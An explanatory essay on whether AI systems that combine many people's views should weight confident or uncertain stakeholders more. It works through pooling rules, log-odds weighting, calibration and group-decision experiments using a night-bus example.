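# Whether AI Systems Should Give More Weight to Confident or to Uncertain Stakeholders

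## What a stakeholder's confidence can mean

AI systems often have to combine many people's views into a single result. A company that trains a language model, for example, has people compare or rate the model's answers and then trains the model towards the answers they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A city might use an AI system to collect residents' opinions on a plan and draft a recommendation. In this context, a stakeholder is a person or group affected by a decision whose view the AI system collects. Stakeholders rarely all agree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should handle the disagreement with methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions.

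Stakeholders also differ in how sure they are. An AI system can count every answer equally, as an ordinary election does, or it can give more weight to surer people on the assumption that they know more or have more at stake. Whether that assumption holds depends on what "sure" means. People use the word for several things, and a weighting formula that suits one meaning can give badly wrong results for another.

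### The night bus

Suppose a city's AI system is advising on a new night bus and asks three residents whether the bus will cover its costs. Ana says she is 90% sure it will, while Ben and Chloe each say they are 60% sure it won't. These percentages are the residents' stated confidence, which may differ from how sure they actually are. The system also asks how much each of them wants the bus.

Two simple methods give different answers about the costs. A majority vote gives "no", two to one. But Ben and Chloe are each only 60% confident in "no", which leaves a 40% chance of "yes". Averaging 90%, 40% and 40% gives about a 57% chance of "yes". Nothing so far shows which method the city should trust.

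The average is an example of a pooling rule, a formula that turns several probability judgements into one. Its general form, the linear pool, multiplies each person's probability by a weight and adds up the results:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where the weights sum to 1.

A weight is the number that sets how much one person's answer moves the combined result. If Ana raises her answer by nine points, the combined result rises by three points if her weight is one third, or by six if it is two thirds. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, notes that people who combine answers this way normally give more weight to those with more expertise.

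Democratic voting usually does not allow one person's ballot to count for more than another's. This follows from a principle theorists call anonymity, which requires that the outcome stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might sometimes depart from this principle, for instance when some evaluators have more experience than others, but they leave open how far democratic norms should apply to AI.

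### Probability and precision

"Confidence" can name at least four things. The questions below would draw them out of a resident one at a time.

| Meaning | A question that asks for it | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is the night bus to cover its costs? | 70% |
| Precision | How much evidence do you have for that number? | The accounts of 100 similar routes |
| Preference strength | How much better or worse off would the bus leave you? | Slightly better off |
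| Preference certainty | How sure are you of that? | Completely |

Probability and precision are easy to confuse because both concern the same claim. One resident might glance at a list of ten similar routes in other cities and see that seven cover their costs. Another might spend a day on the accounts of 100 such routes and find that 70 do. Both say 70%. A newspaper then publishes figures for ten more routes, of which only three cover their costs. The first resident has now seen ten of 20 routes cover their costs and drops to 50%. The second has seen 73 of 110 and drops only to 66%.

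Precision is the name for this difference: how much evidence lies behind a judgement. One can measure it by the number of observations, or by the inverse of the variance, the variance being a measure of how widely an estimate would scatter if one gathered the same amount of evidence again and again. For a proportion p estimated from n independent observations the variance is p(1 − p)/n. That makes 0.021 for the ten routes and 0.0021 for the 100, and so precisions of about 48 and 476. (Real bus routes are not independent draws from one urn, so the true gap would probably be smaller.)

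A probability estimate can be highly precise without being near 0% or 100%. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and puts the chance of heads at 50% has excellent grounds for that number, even though they can't predict the next toss. An AI system would misread them if it took "50%" as a sign that they know little about the coin.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires US intelligence analysts to express the likelihood of an event on a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55–80%. They state separately how confident they are in the basis for the judgement, which may depend on such things as the quantity and quality of the sources and their own understanding of the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that when assessments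 did combine the two, questions from senior readers revealed confusion. If experienced officials confuse "likely" with "high confidence", a resident filling in a city survey is unlikely to do better with a single box marked "How confident are you?"

Asking people how much they know does not fully solve the problem. Tormala and Rucker (2025), reviewing research on attitudes in *Attitudes*, report that how much people know about a topic and how much they feel they know often correlate only weakly. In one experiment they describe, Barden and Petty had participants list their thoughts on an issue, then told them they had listed more, or fewer, than most people. Those told "more" believed they had thought harder about the issue and felt more certain of their attitudes. So asking residents what they looked at (which routes, whose accounts) is probably safer than asking how well informed they feel.

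One person's precision can also vary from topic to topic. Hill imagines a central bank committee with two members, Laura and Ray, who must judge whether an interest rate rise would have only a limited effect on the labour market and on real estate. Laura, a labour specialist, puts the probability of a limited effect at 90% for the labour market and 10% for real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, gives the reverse. Each gives 9% for a limited effect on both. A linear pool with one weight per person gives 9% for both whatever the weights are, and equal weights give 50% for each market separately. Following each specialist on their own subject would give 90% for each market, and 81% for both if the two effects are independent, as the members' own figures imply. The committee might well decide differently at 81% than at 9%. A single confidence weight per person cannot capture these differences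 in precision between topics.

### Strength and certainty of preference

The other two meanings matter when we ask how much each resident wants the bus. Preference strength is how much a person gains or loses from one option rather than another, and preference certainty is how sure the person is about what they want.

A resident who owns a car and would take a proposed night bus perhaps twice a year may have a mild preference for it and be completely certain of that preference. A nurse who finishes work at two in the morning and lives above the planned stop has more at stake. The bus would spare her an hour's walk, but on her nights off it would wake her baby. She knows the bus would make a large difference to her, but she cannot tell whether she would end up better or worse off.

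A neutral answer on a single scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour" can come from indifference or from ambivalence, which Tormala and Rucker describe as a known fault of such scales. The nurse may well tick the middle, and so may a resident who never goes out after dark and does not care either way. One solution they describe is to ask for positive and negative reactions separately. People could also answer with a range. Conitzer and colleagues mention ratings such as "between 7 and 9" as one possible format for feedback. On a scale from −10 to 10, the nurse could then write "between −8 and 8" and the indifferent resident "0".

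Experimental evidence suggests that people can report how much they like something separately from how sure they are, at least about food. Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, showed people pictures of snacks and asked, "How pleased would you be to eat this?" and then, "How sure are you about that?" Very high and very low ratings almost always came with very high certainty. People sometimes gave middling ratings because they did not know what they thought of the snack, and sometimes because they were quite sure it was middling.

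The pattern found with snacks may not carry over to transport policy. If it does, an AI system that gave extra weight to people who were certain of their preferences would often be favoring people with strong likes and dislikes, whether or not its designers intended to. Asking how certain people are would add the most information in the middle of the scale, where it separates the car owner from the nurse.

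Even "certain of my view" can mean two things. Tormala and Rucker distinguish clarity, the sense that one knows what one's attitude is, from correctness, the sense that the attitude is right and that other people should share it. Petrocelli and colleagues asked undergraduates for their opinions on a new university policy, then told them either that most other students agreed with them or that very few did. Those told that most agreed became more certain, particularly that they were correct. A resident who is "absolutely sure" about the night bus might mean that she knows her own mind, which is preference certainty, or she might be making the different claim that anyone who disagrees with her is wrong.

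### Questions of fact, preference and morals

Whether the bus will cover its costs is a question of fact, and if the city runs the bus, the accounts will eventually show the answer. The city can use outcomes like this to check people's calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence turn out right. This check can depend on the decision, because if the city turns the bus down, nobody will learn whether Ana was right. Conitzer and colleagues note that research on "epistemic democracy" treats voting as a way to settle questions of fact, and they expect input from diverse people to make a group less likely to miss something important.

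No outcome can prove a preference false. If Chloe wants the bus, no set of accounts can show that she doesn't. One partial check is to ask again later and see whether the answer holds. In one of Lee and Coricelli's experiments, each participant rated the same 200 snacks three times without knowing that the items would repeat. Ratings that people felt surer of varied less across the three rounds, but the link was weak, with a median correlation of −0.245 between certainty and inconsistency. Another partial check is to separate out any forecasts a preference contains. "I would ride it twice a week" is a factual claim, and the city could compare it with how often Chloe later rides.

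Moral judgements are harder to classify. Suppose the city can pay for the night bus only by cutting a daytime route that older residents rely on. Someone who calls the cut unfair is neither making a forecast nor merely reporting what they want, and they usually think the question has a right answer. But *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) examines an argument by the philosopher Sarah McGrath that on disputed moral questions we lack an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", to tell us who is getting things right. She concludes that we cannot identify moral experts. If she is right, we also have no way to measure anyone's moral calibration, and a person who is 95% sure that the cut is unfair has no track record to support that figure.

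Sherman does not think that this makes all moral judgements equally credible. A judgement deserves less trust if it rests on false information or if a financial interest has probably biased it. McGrath concedes that abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgement. The city could therefore give less weight to the view of a taxi owner who stands to lose his night trade, without claiming to know what is fair. These are reasons to lower a view's weight, however, and neither depends on how sure the person sounds.

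Moral certainty and moral hesitation are both doubtful guides to how much weight a stakeholder's view deserves. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which Luttrell and colleagues gave participants false feedback that their attitudes rested either on morality or on tradition. Participants who believed that their view had a moral basis held to it more firmly in what they intended to do, although the feedback had told them nothing about the issue itself. Conitzer and colleagues cite work by McElfresh and colleagues on kidney allocation, which found that people can become indecisive when their input will have moral implications. Some of that hesitation may come from taking the question seriously, and a rule that gives hesitant people less weight would then penalise them for doing so.

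The question "Should the city run the night bus?" mixes all three kinds of question, so a resident who answers "very sure" could be sure about the accounts, her own wishes or what is fair. An AI system has to ask about each separately to treat them differently.

Even when the questions are asked separately, people may misreport strategically, which means giving a false answer to pull the result towards what they want. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who thinks an AI's response deserves a 3, expects two others to give it a 6, and so reports a 0, which lowers the average from 5 to 4. People can misreport their confidence in the same way. If Ben dislikes the idea of the bus, he can claim to be 95% sure that it will lose money when he is really 60% sure. The average chance of "yes" then falls from 57% to 45%, and the forecast flips to "no" without any new information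 about the costs.

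## Why confident people get more weight on factual questions

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have all answered honestly about the night bus. The majority answer is "no", while the average of their estimates is a 57% chance of "yes". Under some fairly demanding assumptions, probability theory instead gives an 80% chance of "yes". The same calculation explains why a confident person should count for more than a hesitant one.

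### The log-odds weight

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Ana is 90% sure that the bus will cover its costs, which is odds of 9 to 1. Ben and Chloe are each 60% sure that it won't, which is odds of 1.5 to 1 against.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, one takes the odds before seeing the evidence and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose all three residents began by thinking the two outcomes equally likely, at odds of 1 to 1. To get from there to 9 to 1, Ana must have found evidence that is nine times more likely if the bus will pay its way than if it won't. Ben and Chloe must each have found evidence that is 1.5 times more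 likely if it will lose money. If these are three independent pieces of evidence, the AI system can apply them one after another:

1 × 9 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 4

Ben and Chloe outnumber Ana, but their combined evidence favours "no" by only 2.25 to 1, while hers favours "yes" by 9 to 1. Taken together, the evidence gives odds of 4 to 1 for "yes", or a probability of 80%.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, which makes the procedure look like a vote. Each person gets a log-odds weight,

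w = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the chance that the person's answer is right. The system adds the weights of everyone who says "yes", subtracts the weights of everyone who says "no", and goes with "yes" if the total is positive. With natural logarithms, Ana's weight is about 2.2 and Ben and Chloe have about 0.4 each. The total is 1.4, which is the logarithm of 4. Five people as hesitant as Ben would not quite outvote Ana, but six would.

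The economists Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule for combining answers is right more often than this one, if people answer independently and the two options start out equally likely. Shapley and Grofman (1984) proved the same theorem separately in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, then learned that researchers in pattern recognition already knew the mathematics. Berend and Kontorovich (2018) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that machine-learning textbooks call this method naive Bayes. The proof is that the rule always picks the option that people's answers make more probable, and a rule that sometimes picked the less probable option would be wrong more often.

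Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. If one of the two best members decides alone, the group is right 90% of the time. A majority vote lowers this to 87.7%, because the three weaker members can outvote the two stronger ones. Under the best weights, the two stronger members decide whenever they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, which makes the group right 92.7% of the time. So people who know less can still improve on the experts' accuracy if their votes get less weight.

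A modest change in one person's accuracy can also change who decides. In a group whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The best member outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 65%, that person's weight rises to 0.62, so any two members can outvote the third and a simple majority vote is the best rule.

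These examples assume that p, a person's accuracy over many similar questions, is known. Estimating it from a short record is risky. Someone who has answered only one earlier question, and got it right, has a record of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the share of right answers minus one half. This weight is always finite, but a group that uses it can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert.

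Dietrich (2006), in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, shows that if people state their confidence as probabilities instead of just voting, one can put those probabilities straight into the log-odds formula without estimating anyone's accuracy. A person's weight can then change from one question to the next. This requires calibration, meaning that if Ana says 90%, someone who knew only what everybody knows should move to 90% too on hearing it. That is reasonable if Ana is sincere and has reasoned well from that common knowledge and what she has found out herself, but not if she picked her number by tossing a coin.

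Dietrich's formula also covers cases where the two outcomes do not start out equally likely, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose everyone already knew that 70% of similar night buses cover their costs, which is odds of 7 to 3. All three residents have built that fact into their answers, so multiplying the answers together counts it three times. The system has to divide it out twice:

4 ÷ (7/3) ÷ (7/3) ≈ 0.73

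That is a probability of 42%, so the forecast changes to "no". Ana's 90% is less impressive because she started from 70%, while Ben and Chloe must have found something fairly discouraging to drop to 40%. If everyone had started from 30%, the same three answers would give 96%. An AI system that collects only the final percentages can't distinguish these cases, so it should also ask what people would have said before they looked into the matter, or find a sensible starting figure of its own.

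### Adding and averaging

Averaging gives a lower figure than 80%, whichever kind of average one uses. The linear pool averages the probabilities and gives 57%. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, which amounts to multiplying everyone's odds together after raising each to the power of that person's weight:

p/(1 − p) = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × (p₂/(1 − p₂))^w₂ × (p₃/(1 − p₃))^w₃, where the weights sum to 1.

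With equal weights this is the cube root of 4, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, which is 61%.

The logarithmic pool starts from the same total as the Bayesian calculation and then divides it by the number of people. With equal weights and even starting odds, the two methods therefore always agree on "yes" or "no" and differ only in how sure the group should be. If all three residents had said 80%, both averages would give 80%, while the Bayesian sum would give odds of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is more than 98%. The Bayesian answer would be right if each resident had found separate evidence, but if they had all read the same consultant's report, the group would have only one piece of evidence and 80% would be right.

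Dietrich and List (2014) make the same distinction in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*. They argue that log-odds should be averaged when people's opinions rest on shared information and added when the information is private. In their view, the linear pool can be defended as a procedure, but not as a way of getting at the truth.

The linear pool also gives confident people extra influence, though less. Its result is above 50% exactly when the distances from 50% on the "yes" side add up to more than those on the "no" side. When used to decide between yes and no, it is therefore a vote in which each person's weight is their confidence minus 50 percentage points.

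| Stated confidence | Odds | Log-odds weight | Weight in a linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 10 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.85 | 20 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 40 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 49 |

Linear-pool weights and log-odds weights are nearly proportional up to about 70% confidence and diverge above that. In a linear pool, a person who is 99% sure counts for about as much as five people who are 60% sure. With log-odds weights, the same person counts for as much as eleven of them. If Ana went from 90% to 99%, the linear pool would rise from 57% to 60% and the Bayesian figure from 80% to 98%.

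This steep weighting is right if she really is wrong only one time in a hundred, but dangerous if she is overconfident. Someone who says 99% but is right 80% of the time gets more than three times the weight they should have. At 100% the weight is infinite. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) handles that case with a convention that one completely certain person decides for the group, and two who are certain of opposite answers cancel out. This is harmless in a laboratory, but a public consultation will probably attract many people who are 100% sure, so a city would do better to cap the confidence that anyone can enter.

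### Estimates of a quantity

Many factual questions ask for a number instead of a yes or a no. Suppose the city asks how many passengers the night bus will carry each week. Ana estimates 300 and expects to be off by about 50 (her standard deviation), while Ben estimates 200 and expects to be off by about 100. If their errors are independent and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, a combined estimate that gives Ana the weight w and Ben the weight 1 − w has the variance

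w² × 50² + (1 − w)² × 100².

The variance of the combined estimate is smallest when each person's weight is proportional to their precision, which is 1 divided by their variance. Ana's standard deviation is half of Ben's, so her precision is four times his and she gets a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate is 280 passengers with a standard deviation of about 45, which is more precise than Ana's estimate alone. A plain average gives 250 with a standard deviation of about 56, which is less precise than hers.

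Inverse-variance weights depend on how much evidence a person has, whereas log-odds weights depend on how far their probability is from 50%. Using the log-odds formula when people should be weighted by precision can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose two residents each check a different set of 100 similar bus routes, and each finds that 70 cover their costs. Both say 70%. Adding their log-odds gives 84%, but combining their lists gives 140 successes out of 200, which is still 70%.

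The Bayesian calculation fails even though the residents looked at entirely separate routes. It needs their answers to be independent in a particular sense: once we know whether this bus will pay its way, one resident's answer must give no further clue to the other's. Here it does give a clue, because both residents were estimating how often buses like this one pay their way.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose one resident finds that 50 out of 100 routes pay and another finds that 7 out of 10 do. The first resident's 50% has log-odds of zero, so adding the two log-odds gives 70%, while pooling the routes gives 57 out of 110, or 52%. When people's evidence consists of similar past cases, the system should weight their percentages by the number of cases behind them. Adding log-odds is more appropriate when each person knows something separate about this particular bus, such as that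 a factory on the route is about to add a night shift.

### When people share evidence

Dietrich calls the independence assumption "quite radical", and for a city consultation that seems fair. If ten residents read the same consultant's report and each concludes that there is an 80% chance the bus will pay for itself, multiplying their odds gives about a million to one. But the right answer is still 80%, because they all rely on the same evidence. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists who all examine the same X-ray. If the image is poor, it will mislead all of them, and in the worst case their combined opinions contain no more information than one.

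Shared evidence on one side of a disagreement also changes the result. If Ben and Chloe both got their 60% from the same newspaper article, the system should count that article once. The odds are then 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6 to 1, and the probability that the bus will pay is 86% instead of 80%.

Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting people into blocs, so that answers may be related within a bloc but are roughly independent between blocs. Their method finds the best way for each bloc to reach a decision, then gives the bloc a single log-odds weight based on how often that decision is right. Finding the blocs is the hard part for an AI system, because two people who say 60% look the same whether they read the same article or different ones. The system would have to ask what people based their answers on or collect other information besides answers and confidence.

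Dependence between people's errors can make a group more reliable than it looks. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has deceived or bribed that voter. The other two are each right 90% of the time, and nobody knows who is who, so any given voter has a 60% chance of being right. A majority of these voters is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. A unanimous vote, however, is always wrong, because it includes the voter who is certain to be wrong. The case is artificial, but it shows that the same three statements of "60% sure" can support quite different conclusions depending on how people's errors are related.

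### What groups of people actually do

Meyen and colleagues tested whether people who discuss a question weight each other's confidence in roughly this way. They put 21 students into seven groups of three. In each of 12 rounds, every student watched a different rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks and judged whether a fair coin (50% red) or a biased one (60% red) had produced it. The same coin produced all three sequences in a round, and the two coins were equally likely. Each student wrote down an answer and a confidence level from 50% to 100%, and the group then discussed the round and agreed on a joint answer. The design thus satisfied the assumptions of independence and even starting odds.

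The real groups gave the correct answer (the one that the disks best supported) in 76.2% of rounds. Applying log-odds weights to the students' individual answers was also correct in 76.2% of rounds, and a simple majority vote was correct in 66.7%. The gap is this large partly because, in half of the rounds, the researchers chose sequences for which one confident student should outweigh two unsure ones, as Ana outweighs Ben and Chloe. In one of these patterns, the ideal confidences were 76% for the biased coin from one student and 51% for the fair coin from each of the other two, and all the evidence together gave 75% for the biased coin. Majority voting would fall less far behind where confident minorities are rarer.

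The groups seem to have weighted people somewhat more equally than the formula does. Meyen and colleagues measured this by raising each weight to a power β, where β = 1 gives the log-odds rule and β = 0 gives a simple majority vote. Their average estimate of β was 0.67. At that value, four people like Ben would outvote Ana, compared with six under the formula. The estimate is rough because there were only seven groups, and a model with β fixed at 1 fit the data about as well after the researchers accounted for its simplicity. The groups were also less confident in their joint answers than the formula implied they should be.

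Pairs of people are a special case, because with two people the log-odds rule simply means following whoever is more confident. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs two brief displays of striped patches, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided privately which display it was, and if they disagreed they talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, s, as how sharply their answers changed with the difference in contrast. If the two share only how confident they feel, the best sensitivity the pair can reach is

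(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

When two equally good observers combine their judgments according to confidence, their joint sensitivity is 1.41 times what either has alone. If one is only 20% as sensitive as the other, their joint sensitivity is 0.85 times that of the better observer, who would do best to ignore their partner. The better observer gains from combining judgments only if the partner is more than about 41% as sensitive.

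The experiments fitted this formula well. Pairs with similar abilities outperformed their better member. When the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display, the advantage disappeared, and most pairs in which one person had less than 40% of the other's sensitivity did worse than the better member alone. In a further experiment, pairs who learned each other's choices and the correct answers but could not talk did no better than their better member. Other pairs, who could talk but never learned the correct answers, benefited. People evidently learned something from each other's confidence on each trial that they didn't learn from past results.

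*Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds* (Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues, 2011) extends the model to larger groups, and its formulas show why a weak partner can make a group's decisions worse. Each person's confidence corresponds to x/σ, the apparent strength of the signal divided by the noise in their perception. The best combination again uses inverse-variance weights, so each person contributes x/σ². Confidence therefore has to be divided by σ a second time to account for the person's ability, which people can't do if they share only their confidence. This gives an AI system a reason to use any track records it has alongside stated confidence, at least when all the stakeholders are judging the same signal and some are much better at it than others.

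Judging striped patches is very different from forecasting a bus route's finances. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) gave general knowledge questions to 105 pairs. In one condition, people saw their partner's answer and numerical confidence on a screen before answering again. In another, they talked and agreed on a joint answer. Accuracy was highest overall when pairs talked. Pairs with at least one habitually confident person gained more from talking than from seeing the numbers, while pairs of habitually unconfident people gained equally from both. A system that collects percentages through an online form resembles the screen condition, so it may miss what people learn by asking each other for reasons.

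### One person, several levels of confidence

All of these methods work on one question at a time, but many decisions depend on several. Hill imagines a central bank committee on which Laura (labour) and Ray (real estate) each give a 90% chance of a limited effect on their own market and a 10% chance of a limited effect on the other's. They therefore agree on a 9% chance that the effect will be limited in both markets. Hill calls this kind of agreement spurious because they reach the same number for opposite reasons.

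Hill's solution is to record how firmly each person holds each judgement. Each person's beliefs are then a best guess surrounded by wider and wider ranges of probabilities, and the person is more confident in the wider ranges. Laura might insist that the labour figure is above 80% but accept anything up to 50% for real estate. To combine two people's beliefs, one looks for positions that respect what each person holds firmly and gives way on what they hold loosely.

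In a simple version of the method, each person has a separate weight for each issue, and the group's probabilities are those that minimise the weighted sum of squared distances from everyone's answers. Suppose Laura has a weight of 0.75 on the labour market and 0.25 on real estate, and Ray the reverse. If their shared 9% for both markets together gets almost no weight, the method gives

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

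for the labour market, and 70% for real estate by the same reasoning. For a limited effect on both it gives 40%. Two events that each have a 70% chance must happen together at least 40% of the time, and 40% is the possible value closest to the 9% that Laura and Ray agreed on.

That last step is questionable. Laura's and Ray's own numbers imply that the two effects are independent, and two independent events with a 70% chance each happen together 49% of the time. Hill notes that one could ask people how the two markets are related instead of asking directly for the joint probability, which seems better here. Either figure is still far from 9%, which is the main point of the example. The night bus has the same structure if its finances depend on both fuel costs and late-night demand. A bus driver may know about fuel costs and a bar owner about demand.

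Hill allows the issue weights to come from people's own confidence or from whoever combines the answers. An AI system could therefore ask people how sure they are about each part of a question, or set the weights from what it knows about their expertise.

### When equal weights are good enough

In large groups, weighting votes by skill may make little difference. Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022), in *One person, one weight*, simulated large groups of independent voters with various distributions of skill. The best weights were almost always equal or close to equal, and weighted voting almost always gave the same result as a simple majority.

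One reason the weighted vote and the simple majority agree so often is that a large group's majority is very accurate when its members judge independently and are each right more often than not. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 65% of the time, a vote among seven is right 71% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. In a group of 101 where ten people are right 90% of the time and the rest 60%, a simple majority is right about 99.7% of the time, so even perfect weights could barely improve on it.

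Small groups often don't need exact weights either, because many different sets of weights produce the same decisions. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, the log-odds formula gives each strong member about 39% of the total weight and each weak member about 7%. Giving each strong member 26% and each weak member 16% leads to the same decision in every case. A system can therefore misjudge people's abilities considerably and still get the best result, as long as its errors don't change which combinations of people can outvote the rest.

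Migdał and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for groups that judge a common signal. Their formulas imply that when members have similar abilities, a large group using a simple majority vote achieves about 80% of the sensitivity it would have if everyone shared their confidence.

These results favour equal weights in a large consultation, where such weights are also easier to defend to the public. But the results depend on the errors of many independent people cancelling out. If a thousand residents get their views about the night bus from the same three newspapers, the system has closer to three independent answers than a thousand. With so few, the choice of weights can decide the outcome, as it does for Ana, Ben and Chloe.

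## When stated confidence does not track accuracy

The 80% forecast for the night bus depends on people like Ana being right nine times out of ten when they say 90%. If they are right less often, the log-odds formula gives her too much weight. One possible response is to reverse the rule, so that an AI system trusts hesitant people more than confident ones.

### The case for favouring the uncertain

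The argument has three steps:

1. People who know little about a subject tend to overstate how sure they are.
2. High confidence is therefore a sign of low accuracy.
3. An AI system should therefore give hesitant people more weight.

The claim that people who know little tend to be overconfident has some support. *When Confidence and Competence Collide* (Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017) tested it with an online geography game. Each player explored street-level photographs of an unknown place for up to three minutes, marked a guess on a world map and rated it on a four-level scale from "Could be anywhere" to "I know the region!!!" More than half of the players misjudged how close they had come, and those with worse guesses were more likely to overrate them. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because players can't underrate a guess on the wrong continent, which already belongs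 at the lowest level, or overrate one in the right region, which belongs at the highest.

Expertise does not guarantee calibration either. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) reviewed 49 studies in which 530 experts gave probability ranges for quantities in their own fields. About three quarters of the experts failed a statistical test of whether the true values fell inside their ranges as often as the experts had said they would.

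The argument goes wrong in inferring low accuracy from overconfidence. Overconfidence is the gap between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. A resident who claims to be 70% sure and is right 55% of the time has a gap of 15 points, while one who claims to be 85% sure and is right 80% of the time has a gap of five. Although the less accurate resident is more overconfident, the more confident resident is still the better guide. The geography game showed the same pattern. Players with bad guesses overrated themselves most often, yet confidence and correctness had a correlation of 0.46.

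The same is true of claims made at different levels of confidence. Suppose a city's records show that claims made with 90% confidence turn out right 75% of the time, and claims made with 60% confidence turn out right 58% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Share right | Log-odds weight at face value | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 |

People are overconfident when they say they are 60% sure, and much more so when they say 90%. But claims made at 90% are still right more often, so the system should reduce the weight it gives confident people while still giving them more than uncertain people. Once the system corrects for overconfidence, one person at 90% outweighs only three people at 60% instead of five.

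Reversing the weighting, so that less confident people count for more, would be right if accuracy fell as confidence rose. If claims made with 90% confidence were right 55% of the time and claims made with 60% confidence were right 65% of the time, the weights would be 0.20 and 0.62, so the hesitant person would count for about three times as much as the confident one. If claims made with 90% confidence were right only 40% of the time, their weight would be negative, and a very confident "yes" would be evidence for "no". The city can't tell which of these situations it is in from the confidence figures alone, so it needs to know how often such claims have been right.

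### Questions that fool most people

Accuracy sometimes falls as confidence rises, but *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) begins with a task on which choosing the more confident answer improved accuracy. Thirty-eight people worked alone on the striped-patch task that Bahrami and colleagues had used with real pairs. Koriat then paired them for analysis only and, for each trial, took the more confident member's answer. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair. Taking the most confident answer among three people raised the figure to 71.9%.

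The results changed on questions that most people get wrong, such as whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. In one study, Koriat used drawings that mislead most people about which of two lines is longer or which of two shapes is larger. Taking the more confident person's answer for each drawing was right 19.9% of the time, which was worse than either member of the pair did alone (26.6% and 25.2%). Taking the less confident person's answer did best, at 31.9%.

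This is probably the best evidence for favouring uncertain people, but the less confident person was still wrong two times out of three. Anyone who knew beforehand that a question was misleading would do better by choosing the opposite of the more confident person's answer, which would be right 80% of the time. Koriat picked these drawings because they mislead people, so we can't use the results to estimate how common such questions are.

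Koriat's explanation is that people call to mind a handful of clues and feel sure when the clues agree. People with similar experience draw on similar clues, so confidence tracks how popular an answer is, and popular answers are usually but not always true. Similarly, residents who see empty streets at two in the morning may feel certain that nobody would ride the night bus, but the streets may be empty because there is no bus.

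Such questions are hard to recognise in advance. Ralph Hertwig of the University of Basel told The Psychologist that whether any cues could identify them was an important question for future research. One possibility is to ask people how they expect others to answer. Without such a cue, averaging everyone's answers is safer than always following the most confident person, according to Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016). However, they tested this on repeated judgements by the same person, not on groups.

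Letting people talk does not reliably solve the problem. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had 40 pairs of students discuss which of two lines was longer, and other pairs discuss geography questions. Discussion made them more accurate on questions that most people get right. On questions that most people get wrong, it made them less accurate and more confident in their mistakes. Discussion may work better where someone can prove the answer. Koriat cites experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which people who heard a good argument for the right solution to a reasoning problem often accepted it, however sure they had been of the wrong one. A resident could win over the others by pointing out an arithmetic error in the bus's budget, but probably not with a hunch about demand.

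Discussion can also go wrong when the least accurate person is more confident than the most accurate. In Fu and colleagues' geography game, players guessed alone, then joined a team chat and agreed on a joint guess. In 227 teams, the player with the worst guess was more confident than the player with the best. In 37% of these teams, the joint guess was further from the target than the members' own guesses had been on average, compared with 26% of the other teams. Most of the 227 teams still did no worse than their average member.

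Even when teammates' guesses were equally good, the more confident one tended to pull the joint guess further towards their own and to bring up more ideas. Fu and colleagues found that confident players were more likely to say "might" and "probably", while hesitant players were more likely to say "guess" and "could". An AI system that inferred residents' confidence from cautious wording in their comments could therefore easily get it backwards.

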